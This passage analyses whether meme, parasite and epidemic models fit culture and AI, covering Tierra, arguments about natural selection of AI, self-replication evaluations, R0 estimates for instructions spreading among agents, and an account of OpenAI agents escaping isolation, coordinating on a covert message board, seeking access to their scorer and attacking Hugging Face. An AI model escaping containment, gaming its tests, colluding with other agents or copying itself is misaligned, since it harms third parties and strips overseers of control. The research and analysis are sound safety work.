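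Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture that passes from brain to brain by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. He modelled it on the gene and wrote that memes, like any replicators, succeed when they last, produce many copies and are copied accurately. A "selfish" meme is common because people keep copying it, whether or not it does them any good, and the word doesn't imply that the meme has motives.

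In *Viruses of the Mind* (1993), an essay largely about religion, Dawkins compared certain beliefs to computer viruses. A computer is vulnerable because it readily copies information and follows instructions contained in it. Dawkins thought that minds, especially children's, do both. He exempted scientific ideas, arguing that people test them before accepting them. With this exemption, the label depends on why people pass an idea on, so anyone calling a belief a virus would have to show that people keep it for some reason other than evidence or usefulness. Dawkins's critics did not think he had shown this for religion.

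Switching the analogy from genes to viruses also introduces a host. A gene helps to build the body that carries it, so it has no host in the ordinary sense. In *The Parasitic Meme*, the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that a meme is better compared with a parasite. His comparison includes a host, but it also adds a claim about harm that the idea of a replicator does not support.

In *An Objection to the Memetic Approach to Culture* (2000), the anthropologist Dan Sperber set out three requirements for one thing to be a copy of another: the earlier thing must help to cause the later one, the two must be alike, and the later one must get what makes them alike from the earlier one. Contagious yawning meets the first two requirements but not the third. One person's yawn can set off another's, and the two look much the same, but nobody learns the form of a yawn by seeing one. Sperber argued that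 most culture spreads more like this than the theory of memes implies. Listeners take in a few clues and rebuild the idea with knowledge and habits they already have, so versions of a story resemble each other partly because the minds that rebuild them are similar.

Dawkins answered complaints about poor copying with the example of a child who watches someone fold a paper boat. The child copies the instructions ("fold the corners to the middle") and corrects the teacher's slips, so the design survives being passed on many times. Sperber responded that nobody can see an instruction, so the child has to infer what the teacher was trying to do, using abilities that the demonstration did not supply.

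Accidental details can help show whether people are copying a text or reconstructing it. If a misspelling in a chain letter turns up in later letters, people have copied the text. If versions that started out very different become more alike with retelling, people are probably reconstructing it. The test also applies to language models, because two models can produce similar passages after learning from similar text, without either having passed anything to the other. It will matter for chatbot personas, which some writers treat as the symptom of a replicating text.

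Sperber's objection does not rule out selection among ideas. Gil-White (2008), a critic of memetics, describes how its supporters concluded from the fact that genes are replicators that every Darwinian process needs them. But Lewontin's conditions require only resemblance. If people's beliefs resemble those of the people they learned from, and some beliefs spread to more learners than others, the mix of beliefs will change. Poor copying does weaken the case for expecting this process to build complicated adaptations, since each retelling may undo earlier improvements.

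Boudry and Hofhuis (2018), in *Parasites of the mind*, defend a narrower use of the parasite comparison. They begin by asking how a cultural item could develop purposes of its own that conflict with those of the people who hold it, a question they call Millikan's challenge, after the philosopher Ruth Millikan. In an earlier draft, *Attack of the Memes!* (2016), they said that talk of memes is vacuous or superfluous if nobody can answer this question. They also refuse to count a habit as a parasite just because it leads people to have fewer children. Contraception does that, but it serves the purposes of the people who use it.

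Their example of a real mind parasite is the belief in witchcraft in early modern Europe. Courts in many places tortured suspects until they named others they had supposedly seen at a witches' gathering. One trial could thus supply the accused for the next, and sceptics had reason to keep quiet. The belief could sustain itself this way without anyone designing the arrangement. The case is a reasonable answer to the challenge, though a historian could offer a rival explanation wherever officials gained money or authority from the trials. The parasite comparison is useful only for the part of the persecution that people's own interests don't explain. This is a much more modest claim than saying that culture in general consists of viruses. *Comment on Boudry* (2018), a reply published in the journal *teorema*, likewise treats memetics as a perspective that existing disciplines can use occasionally.

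### Programs that evolved parasites

Tierra is a simulation in which the word "parasite" is close to literal. The biologist Thomas Ray described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). It runs on a virtual computer (a program that imitates a computer), where short programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the ancestor of these programs himself but set no goal for them. The ancestor used its 80 instructions to find its own beginning and end, request a block of memory, copy itself there one instruction at a time and start the copy. The system occasionally changed an instruction at random, and when memory filled up, it deleted programs, mostly the oldest.

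The copying section in each program began with a marker. When a program needed that section, the system searched nearby memory for the marker and could find it in a neighbouring program. Programs could run a neighbour's code but could not overwrite it. Before long, programs appeared that had lost their own copying section and reproduced by running a neighbour's. The first had about 45 instructions. These programs were shorter, so they took less time to copy, but they could not reproduce alone, much as a virus cannot reproduce without a cell's ribosomes.

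Other programs then evolved resistance to these parasites, and some became hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, that code caused it to copy the hyper-parasite from then on. The University of Delaware magazine Messenger reported that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Ray also found that programs shrank fastest when mutations affected about one individual in four per generation, and that at higher rates the whole population sometimes died out.

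Even in Tierra, the harm needs checking, because Ray told the magazine that some parasites did their hosts none. A parasite ran its neighbour's code on its own share of processor time, so the host lost nothing directly, although the parasite's offspring took up memory that the host's offspring might have used. A biologist might call that competition combined with commensalism. The hyper-parasites did clearer harm, because they used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves.

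Ray started with a program that could already reproduce. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether such programs could arise by themselves. They filled a simulation with 131,072 strings of 64 random characters. Only ten of the 256 possible characters were instructions in the simple programming language they had adapted. In each round the computer joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves again. No rule rewarded copying. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, stable self-replicators took over within 16,000 rounds. One replicator's code read the same in both directions, so it produced a working copy even though it wrote itself backwards over its partner.

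To find out where the replicators came from, the researchers gave each character a tag that travelled with it whenever a program copied it. Each run started with about eight million different tags. Without a replicator, the number fell slowly to about three million, but when one appeared, a few tags quickly filled most of the population. Replicators arose even when the researchers switched random mutation off, and they concluded that most came from programs rewriting themselves and each other.

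Replicators can therefore arise without anyone intending to make one, but how widely this holds depends on the environment and the programming language. Every string in the simulation gets a turn to run and to overwrite another, which ordinary computers do not let stray files do. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no replicators appear in a minimal language called SUBLEQ, in which even the shortest handwritten ones are considerably longer than in the languages where replicators did appear. We also can't infer from chance rewriting of short strings whether an AI model will copy its own weights, which are far larger. If a model does copy them, it will be because training has given it the skills to do so.

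### The claim that AI is already under natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution will shape AI whether or not anyone wants it to. He bases this on Lewontin's conditions. AI systems vary because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and designs, and because rivals imitate what works. Some systems spread much further than others.

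Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Early browsers displayed simple pages. Later ones gained features such as tabs and pop-up blockers, which attracted users, and Internet Explorer lost its users when it failed to keep up. Microsoft's replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. No browser made a copy of itself, but he points out that the Price equation requires only similarity between one version and the next.

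Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at others' expense, even if it doesn't intend to. He imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and competitors will copy it. He expects that, over many generations, the most influential agents will be those that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. He accepts that unprecedented coordination between companies and countries could prevent this.

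Hendrycks is right that AI products meet Lewontin's conditions, but so do other products, such as umbrellas and breakfast cereals. When the conditions are met, some traits will become more common, but the conditions don't determine which ones. To predict selfishness, Hendrycks also needs a premise about what makes an AI system succeed. His story about the two companies provides one, but the story is hypothetical, and its outcome would change if customers, courts or insurers punished the company whose agent broke the law.

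### Breeders and escaped populations

Boudry and Friederich find the weak point of Hendrycks's argument in his use of the term "natural selection". His conditions cover any process in which some variants leave more descendants, including dog breeding, but his expectation of selfish behaviour comes from wild animals. Breeders have made dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. The difference is who controls reproduction, which is also the usual biological test of whether an animal is domesticated. By this test, today's AI systems are domesticated. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, people at the company decided what to build next. The model did not produce its successor by competing with other models and leaving altered copies of itself.

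Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems for their ability to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the results depend on what the breeders want. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they went feral and began to copy themselves and compete without human supervision.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have since argued, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), that this is closer than Boudry and Friederich suppose. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Tierra is an ecosystem, though a confined one. Müller and his colleagues think some current methods are moving towards ecosystems, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly uses a language model to rewrite a coding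 agent and keeps an archive of the results. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that the agents' chances of having descendants depend largely on their scores in two sets of programming tests that people chose, so people still set the criteria even though the method automates the breeding.

Müller and colleagues also object that nobody has central control over AI. Anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, and platforms that use AI may favour whatever holds people's attention or gets past filters. Boudry answers that breeding can have many breeders, since thousands of farmers produced the old varieties of crops without a central plan. He compares AI companies that end up producing something addictive to tobacco companies, whose cigarettes are harmful because of what the makers wanted. This is a good answer to the objection that AI evolves blindly, but users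 may suffer the same harm whether or not it does.

Their strongest objection is that developers choose AI systems for intelligence, which might help the systems escape control, whereas breeders chose cattle for milk and dogs for their coats, traits that did not help the animals escape. Boudry points to chess computers, which people have improved for decades without making them any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while developers are now making agents better at writing code, using other computers and working for long periods without help. Boudry is right that these skills do not give an agent any drive to escape, but they would make an escape easier if something else triggered one.

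In a follow-up post, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry returned to the question of what selection acts on. A moth whose wings mimic an owl's eyes leaves more descendants when the mimicry fools a bird, but a chatbot that deceives a user in a conversation does not cause more copies of itself to exist. Boudry treats such behaviour as imitation of the human writing the model was trained on. The argument holds for a single conversation, but developers can accidentally select for deception if they train on users' ratings and users rate convincing falsehoods highly.

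One reader of the post cited the OpenAI agents that broke out of an isolated test environment in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader saw the many short-lived processes the agents started as a form of replication. Starting processes is a kind of copying, but selection requires copies that inherit differences and make further copies. An agent can also do serious damage to another company's computers while its weights remain on its developer's servers. The incident is evidence of poor containment. Because containment keeps breeders in control, the incident is relevant to how likely a feral population is, but it isn't an example of one.

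Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, either by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He disagrees with Müller and colleagues mostly about how soon this could happen, which depends partly on what current models can do.

### What tests of self-replication have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. These include getting access to money and computing power, obtaining a copy of the weights, starting it on a new machine and keeping it running there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of its 20 tests of these abilities. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded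 more than 60 per cent of the time.

The models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining computing power, but still struggled to install themselves on a new machine and stay there. A real attempt would require completing all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If four steps each had an independent 60 per cent chance of working, the whole sequence would have only about a 13 per cent chance. AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. According to Transformer's news article on the report, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI also said there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting self-replication spontaneously.

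These figures describe models from 2025. Agents have become considerably more capable since then, so the judgement about real-world conditions may already be out of date. Better scores would still resolve only part of the question, because a model that made one exact copy of itself when told to would have reproduced without evolving. Evolution would also require copies that differed in ways they passed on, and enough generations for those differences to affect which copies survived.

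AI systems evolve in Lewontin's minimal sense, as maize and web browsers do. This does not imply that they will become selfish, because people still decide which systems continue, and those people's aims are a better guide to what the systems will be like. Selfishness would be a serious hypothesis for agents that copied themselves without permission, passed on their differences and competed for computers. So far, such populations are known only from closed simulations such as Tierra.

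## Checking whether it spreads like an infection

An instruction can spread among AI agents even if the agents never copy themselves, just as influenza can spread through a town whose population stays the same. People who call a post, a product or an instruction "viral" usually expect it to grow explosively from a small start. In an epidemic, that growth depends on each case causing further cases. The number of cases grows if each one causes more than one other on average, and shrinks if it causes fewer. To apply this to a technology, we need to know whether earlier cases cause later ones, and how many each causes.

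### Working out R0

The basic reproduction number, or R0, is the average number of new infections one case causes when everyone else is susceptible. In the simplest model it is a product of three quantities:

R0 = contacts per day × chance of transmission per contact × days infectious

The first two multiplied together give the new infections per day, and the third gives the number of days on which they can happen.

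Suppose an AI agent picks up an instruction to pass that same instruction on to other agents. It messages 20 other agents a day, 10 per cent of them adopt the instruction, and each keeps it for 0.4 days before its memory is cleared. The first agent therefore passes the instruction to an average of 20 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.8 others, which is the R0. Those agents pass it to an average of 0.64 more, and so on. The chain dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first.

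Now suppose memory lasts a full day and nothing else changes. R0 is then 20 × 0.1 × 1, or 2, so the average number of new cases doubles at each step and passes 1,000 at the tenth. R0 depends on the setting as well as the instruction, so nobody can work it out from the text alone.

An R0 of 2 does not guarantee an outbreak. If each of the 20 agents decides independently, the first agent has a 12 per cent chance of persuading nobody. Some other chains die out a few steps later, which brings the total to about 18 per cent of all chains.

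The formula also assumes that each message goes to a new agent. If memory lasted ten days, the formula would give an R0 of 20. But an agent that messaged the same 20 others every day would persuade only about 13 of them, because many of its later messages would go to agents that had already adopted the instruction. Growth also slows as fewer agents remain to be persuaded.

When agents differ, a simple average can mislead. Suppose each infected email agent passes an instruction to two coding agents, and each infected coding agent passes it to an average of 0.3 email agents. Every round trip multiplies the number of cases by 2 × 0.3, or 0.6, so the instruction dies out, even though the first step alone looks like the start of an epidemic. To account for such differences, epidemiologists list how many new cases of each type a case of each type produces, and calculate the long-run growth from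 the whole list.

### Computer viruses and the Code Red worm

The epidemic model has worked well for some malicious software. According to *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), a survey of network research, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White extended epidemic models to computer viruses in 1991. They used a directed random graph, a network whose links are placed at random and run one way. One-way links suit the subject because someone who gives programs to a colleague may never get any back. In their model, a virus becomes widespread only if infected machines pass it on faster than people clean them, so imperfect protection can be enough to stop an epidemic.

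The Code Red worm of July 2001 was an even better match. It infected web servers running a Microsoft program, then tried internet addresses at random to find more. The simplest epidemic model assumes that every individual is equally likely to meet every other, which is rarely true of people but was nearly true of this worm. David Moore, Colleen Shannon and Jeffery Brown counted more than 359,000 computers infected in less than 14 hours.

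Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver fitted the growth in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002) with the equation

rate of change of *a* = *Ka*(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the infected share of the vulnerable machines and *K* is the number of others that one infected machine can infect per hour at the start. They estimated *K* at 1.8. At that rate the number of infections doubles about every 23 minutes at first, and the share rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent in about five hours. The factor (1 − *a*) slows the growth, because more and more attempts reach machines that are already infected.

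An earlier version of Code Red spread much more slowly because of a programming mistake. Every copy started its random number generator from the same value, so they all tried the same addresses in the same order. They made plenty of contacts, but mostly with machines that other copies had already tried. Even for a worm, contacts count towards R0 only if they reach new hosts.

### Networks with a few very busy members

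Unlike Code Red, many computer viruses of the 1990s survived for a long time while infecting only a small fraction of computers. This is hard to explain in a model where every computer has about the same number of links, because a virus with a spreading rate below the threshold disappears and one well above it becomes common. *The Spread of Viruses and Bugs in Self Organizing Networks* (2011) points out that all these viruses would need spreading rates just above the threshold.

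The physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani proposed an explanation in 2001. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, they analysed data on real computer viruses and built a model in which a few computers have enormous numbers of links. A network is scale-free when the number of links per member follows a power law, so no number of links is typical. The members with the most links, called hubs, are more likely to catch an infection and can pass it to more others.

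An infection's spreading rate is the rate at which it crosses a link divided by the rate at which people clean infected computers. In one approximation, the infection persists if its spreading rate exceeds a threshold equal to the average number of links per computer divided by the average of the square of that number. Suppose 990 computers have 4 links each and 10 have 300. The average is about 7 links, but the average square is about 916, so the threshold is roughly 0.008. If all 1,000 computers had 7 links, the threshold would be 0.14, nearly 20 times higher. As a scale-free network grows, its largest hubs gain more links, and the threshold approaches zero.

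In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the usual threshold when they limited how uneven the connections could be. Cohen's early measurements of program sharing showed a few very active accounts, which fits the general idea.

An infection can stay rare even when the threshold vanishes. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* reports that the infected share is exponentially small at low spreading rates, which is how the model accounts for viruses that are rare but persistent. The threshold reaches zero only in an infinitely large network.

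The pattern of links also affects spread. In *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, Víctor Eguíluz and Konstantin Klemm studied networks that have hubs but are also highly clustered, meaning that two neighbours of the same computer are often linked to each other. They found that clustering and correlations between neighbours' numbers of links protect such networks, and the internet has both. In a tight cluster, many of an infected computer's contacts are with neighbours that have already caught the infection from another computer. The presence of hubs is therefore not enough to predict that anything will spread through a network.

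### Why popularity is weak evidence of contagion

Epidemic growth requires chains in which the people who receive something send it to others, who send it on again. A video can reach millions of people without such chains if a celebrity posts it to ten million followers, yet people often call a video viral because of the size of its audience.

Sharad Goel, Ashton Anderson, Jake Hofman and Duncan Watts measured the difference in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, published online in 2015. For each item, they drew a tree linking each person who shared it to the person they got it from. They then averaged the number of steps between every pair of people in the tree. If one person sends an item directly to 99 others, the average is just under 2, and it stays below 2 however many people receive the item that way. If the item passes from person to person along a single line of 100 people,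 the average is about 34.

They applied this measure to about a billion sharing events on Twitter, covering news stories, videos, images and petitions. Equally popular items spread in very different ways, from a single broadcast to many generations of sharing. But the average was typically low, even for the most popular items, whose success depended largely on the size of their biggest broadcast. A simple infection model with low infectiousness, run on a network with hubs, reproduced many of the broad patterns, so the epidemic model needed changing more than discarding.

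Sometimes a single contact isn't enough to pass something on. For *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010), the sociologist Damon Centola recruited 1,528 people to an online health community and gave each a set of anonymous "health buddies". When a buddy registered for a health forum, the participant received a message about it. In some networks, people's buddies were mostly linked to each other. In the others, he linked people at random but gave everyone the same number of buddies.

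An infection would normally spread faster through the random networks, because their links keep reaching new groups. Registration instead spread roughly four times as fast in the clustered networks, reaching about 54 per cent of people there and 38 per cent in the random ones. People were more likely to register after a second buddy had done so, and clustering made them more likely to receive a second message. The repeated contacts that slow a computer virus in Eguíluz and Klemm's networks therefore helped this behaviour to spread. Someone using a standard infection model to choose where to introduce the behaviour would have wrongly picked the random networks.

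A cascade is the full set of shares that descend from one original post. Two groups of cascades can differ in shape mainly because they differ in size, so a difference in shape may not mean that they spread in different ways. In 2018, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral reported that false news on Twitter travelled farther, deeper and more broadly than true news. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander compared true and false stories whose cascades had the same number of shares, and the differences in shape almost disappeared.

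A more infectious item tends to produce bigger cascades, and bigger cascades tend to be deeper. The false stories may therefore have spread by the same process as the true ones, but with a higher chance of transmission at each step. However, when Juul and Ugander matched cascades of videos, pictures, news stories and petitions by size, the cascades still differed in shape, so these types of content may well have spread by different processes.

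### Instructions passed between AI agents

Researchers have recently begun to test whether text can spread among AI agents in the same way. Text could spread because agents read messages and files, keep notes, and write things that other agents read. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas and goals that lead the agents that adopt them to pass them on. The researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite candidate texts and kept those that spread best, rather than waiting for such ideas to appear by chance.

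In one set of experiments, six agents worked on a shared programming project. One started with an idea, which was mostly benign in some runs, such as a love of whales, and harmful in others, such as the supremacy of AI over people. That agent could only send messages, and the other five had ordinary instructions. A separate model read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as infected only if the file clearly advocated the idea.

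Harmful ideas generally spread less well, and adoption varied greatly between models. The AI supremacy text spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2, but agents running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not adopt it. Adoption was also low when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to persuade the rest. In the fully connected teams, the first agent did much of the spreading itself, so a high infection rate there was more like a broadcast than an epidemic.

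The researchers tested longer chains by letting agents meet in pairs and wiping their conversations afterwards, so that an idea could survive only in files. They followed some ideas for up to ten steps. If a meeting transmits an idea with probability *p*, an infected agent needs to meet more than 1/*p* others for the number of infected agents to grow. If one meeting in five transmits the idea, for example, the agent needs to meet more than five others. This is the R0 formula with the number of contacts and the duration combined into a count of meetings.

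Many of the ideas changed as they spread. A text about American dominance turned into one about the importance of the agents' own computer system, and a text about the rights of AI lost its demands but kept an invitation to join a "chain of minds". In one such run, the infection rate held steady while the original ideology faded, so someone who counted only infections would have concluded that the ideology was spreading. Sperber's objection to memes applies here, because agents rebuild an idea when they restate it in their own words. The texts that lasted best usually included an instruction to copy them word for word. A short warning in an agent's instructions prevented nearly all infections.

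*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes a setting closer to ordinary office work. Each simulated person had a private AI assistant, and the assistants could not contact each other. An instruction could spread only if one assistant remembered it and put it into a document, and a person then shared that document with someone whose assistant read it. The researchers built 36 such settings with 3 to 12 assistants each. In larger simulations using GPT-5.6 Luna, the instruction reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants, through chains of up to eight steps.

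These figures show that transmission is possible without direct contact between agents, but they come from favourable conditions. The researchers refined the text separately for each model, and in the main experiments an outside service restored the text whenever an assistant used it. Without this service, the text degraded as assistants summarised and paraphrased it. The figures are therefore evidence of what a determined attacker might do, but provide little evidence of how often instructions spread by accident.

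*AgentWorm* (2026) calculates R0 values of 2.00 to 4.20 by multiplying an assumed five contacts per cycle by measured success rates of 0.40 to 0.84. With two contacts, the same success rates would give 0.8 to 1.68, and the infection would die out at the lower value. The figures also cover only one cycle. When the study includes recovery, assuming that 5 per cent of infected agents recover per cycle, its threshold ratio is 21 to 32. These R0 values are derived very differently from those for measles, so putting "R0 = 4.2" next to a measles figure could mislead readers.

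Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, are more cautious about R0. They use the same formula for agents, but treat its value as something to be measured in a running system. Their experiments cover a single step. In 20 test scenarios, they gave models either a legitimate task, a direct harmful request, or the record of another agent already partway through the harmful task. The four models in the main comparison took harmful actions in 0 to 5 per cent of the legitimate tasks and 40 to 95 per cent of the harmful tasks they took over partway through. The rates for the tasks taken over were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than the same models' rates for direct requests.

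Each model tried each scenario once under each condition, so 5 per cent means a single case out of 20. The experiment also didn't test whether a model that had taken a harmful action would pass the idea to another model. It does support the more limited claim that an agent may readily continue a harmful action even if it would hardly ever start one.

The studies cover different parts of the formula.

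| Study | Contacts | Chance of transmission | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Set by the experiment | Measured in teams and over chains of up to ten steps | Tested by wiping conversations between meetings |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Set by simulated exchanges of documents | Measured through the number of assistants reached | Tested over 10 to 20 time steps |
| *AgentWorm* | Assumed to be five per cycle | Measured at 0.40 to 0.84 | Assumed, with 5 per cent recovering per cycle |
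| Wu and colleagues | Not measured, though they found possible routes between agents | Harmful action after exposure measured at 40 to 95 per cent | Not measured |

None of them measured how often agents in everyday use pass text to agents they have not interacted with before. That rate could easily determine whether R0 is above or below 1.

### When copies act alike without infecting each other

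If 50 guests fall ill after a wedding, they may have infected one another, or they may all have eaten the same contaminated chicken. Epidemiologists call the second case a common-source outbreak. No guest infected another, so R0 does not apply, and keeping the guests apart would not have helped.

Similar behaviour among AI agents is unusually easy to mistake for contagion. Thousands of agents may run the same weights, with nearly the same instructions, on similar tasks. If one responds to an obstacle by looking for a way around the rules, many others probably will too, even if they never communicate. Suppose 1,000 copies face an impossible task and each has a 40 per cent chance of trying to cheat. About 400 will try, and if some take longer than others to give up on the honest approach, the total will rise over time like the case count in an epidemic.

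Shared weights also complicate cases where transmission does occur. In the example with an R0 of 2, a 10 per cent chance of adoption could mean that every agent adopts the instruction one time in ten, or that one agent in ten runs a model that always adopts it while the rest never do. R0 is 2 either way, because 2 of the 20 agents that an infected agent contacts adopt the instruction. In the first case, the instruction would eventually reach about 80 per cent of a large, well-mixed population, if agents that had dropped it never took it up again, but in the second it could never reach more than 10 per cent. The sharp differences between models in the mind virus experiments suggest that the second case could occur in practice.

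### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a real case with unusually detailed records. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated but found a way to use shared software as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

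Much of what the agents did could have had a common cause. About 95 per cent of them ran the same internal research model. All or nearly all were working on tasks from one cybersecurity test, whose makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken in the way the instructions require. Agents given an impossible task had a reason to look for ways to cheat, and because they shared software, they had the same place to look.

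Some inventions clearly appeared more than once. The agent that started the main message board did not know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Another agent created a personal mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later, an agent who had trouble with the crowded board came up with the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Someone who only counted mailboxes would have mistaken the second for a copy of the first.

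The records also contain good evidence of transmission. One agent examined another's mailbox about seven minutes after the mailbox appeared, noted the naming pattern and made its own mailbox in the same style. Agents also consistently began their messages with "zz", which put the messages at the top of a list sorted in reverse. Many other openings would have been possible, so the shared choice points to copying, as a shared misspelling does in chain letters.

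The attack also followed a message. Participation rose rapidly from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to over 90 per cent after one agent found a method that worked and another posted a reproduction of it. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined. If they had all had the idea independently, we would expect their start times to depend mainly on when their own tasks began. Instead, hundreds switched from other projects within hours of the same post.

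The 90 per cent is not the chance that a typical agent would join, because the agents on the board were already inclined to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and these were the ones that had gone looking for unauthorised help, often because their tasks were impossible. METR also used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about or access to the program that would score them, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, but the results suggest that a shared motive made agents receptive and that they learned from the board how to act on it.

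R0 would be a poor summary even of the part that did spread. Hundreds of agents could read a single post, so the attack grew largely by broadcast. Posts also remained after the agents that wrote them had stopped running, and a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method of signing messages that the first group had left there. The nearest biological comparison is an infection that people catch from contaminated water, where contacts between people are the wrong thing to count.

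Better evidence would come from agents that had no access to the board. METR's analysis covers only agents that used it, so it cannot show how often the others attempted something similar. Researchers could give the same model the same tasks with and without a working board. If the attack appeared equally often in both groups, the common cause would be enough to explain it. Researchers could also change an arbitrary detail in a post and see whether later agents reproduced the change. Or they could give the post to a model from another developer to see how much the response depended on shared weights.

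Wu and colleagues are similarly cautious about how the agents came together. They suggest that agents might have learned where to find the board through hidden channels, but that common inputs or independent discovery could also explain it. The same uncertainty applies to a second case they describe, in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki. The number of posts shows how active the agents were, but doesn't explain how they found the wiki.

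Code Red grew like an epidemic, with each infected machine finding others at a rate that people could measure. Popular posts also spread, but often not like an epidemic, because a few large broadcasts can reach millions of people. Experiments have shown that instructions can pass along chains of AI agents, but nobody has measured an R0 above 1 in everyday use. Transmission did occur among agents in the Hugging Face incident, but their shared model and tasks had already made them likely to act alike, so the number that joined can't be used to measure contagion.

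## Checking whether the host is harmed, and who benefits

Calling a technology a parasite implies that it harms its users and that something else benefits. Wide use doesn't establish the harm, because a technology can spread to almost everyone and still do them good. Biologists can check for both harm and benefit with a tapeworm, but with a phone, a social media platform or a chatbot, it takes some work just to decide what would count as harm and who benefits.

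### Brown and Brooks on smartphones

The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argue in *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?* (2025) that many people's phones have become parasites. Their summary for general readers, *The six-legged smart phone* in Open Forum, starts from the usual biological definition of a parasite and the example of head lice, which live on human blood and cause itching without benefiting people.

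Brown and Brooks argue that phones began as mutualists because they helped people stay in touch, find their way and look things up. Mutualists can evolve into parasites, and Brown and Brooks think something similar happened with phones. Some of the most popular apps came to serve the interests of their makers and advertisers more than those of their users. The companies record what keeps people scrolling and use that data to keep them scrolling longer. This harms users through lost sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders.

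Brown and Brooks then ask how hosts stop a partner from exploiting them. On the Great Barrier Reef, small fish called cleaner wrasse eat parasites and dead skin off larger fish. Sometimes a wrasse cheats and bites its client, and the client may then chase it away or stop visiting. To do this, the client must be able to detect the exploitation and respond to it. Phone users have trouble with both. Companies don't advertise the features that keep people hooked, and someone who needs a phone for banking and government services can't easily stop using it. Brown and Brooks therefore doubt that individual choice will be enough. They favour collective measures such as Australia's ban on social media for under-age users and limits on addictive features and on the collection and sale of personal data.

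The claim is more moderate than the paper's title might suggest. In *Smartphones* (2025), a statement from ANU, Brown's university, she says that the comparison applies to some apps and "at least some of the time". In ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, she stresses how much phones have done for people with disabilities or diabetes, and suggests that users stop and ask who is benefiting. It makes more sense to ask this about each app than about a whole phone, since the same phone may have a map that only helps its owner and a video feed that mostly doesn't help them.

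### Whether the phone is part of the mind

Brown and Brooks wrote their paper against the extended-mind thesis, the view that thinking sometimes takes place partly outside the head. The best-known example, from a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease. He writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up when he needs them. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and so is part of his mind. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended cognition* (2019) lists smartphones, pencil and paper, and a spouse who remembers appointments among the alleged examples.

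Brown and Brooks reply that companies make phones to manipulate the people who use them, whereas nobody makes a notebook or a map for that purpose. In Downes's (2025) summary of their alternative, phones are symbiotic partners whose activity partly reflects the goals of the companies behind them. On this view, a phone is outside the mind and can help or harm it.

A commenter in a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces, objected that people's own minds often work against them too. Brown and Brooks could answer that a smoker's brain doesn't produce a craving for cigarettes on a company's behalf, however harmful the craving is. But Clark and Chalmers's argument is about what a process does rather than who controls it. If someone tampered with Otto's notebook so that every route led him past a certain shop, he would still be using it to remember.

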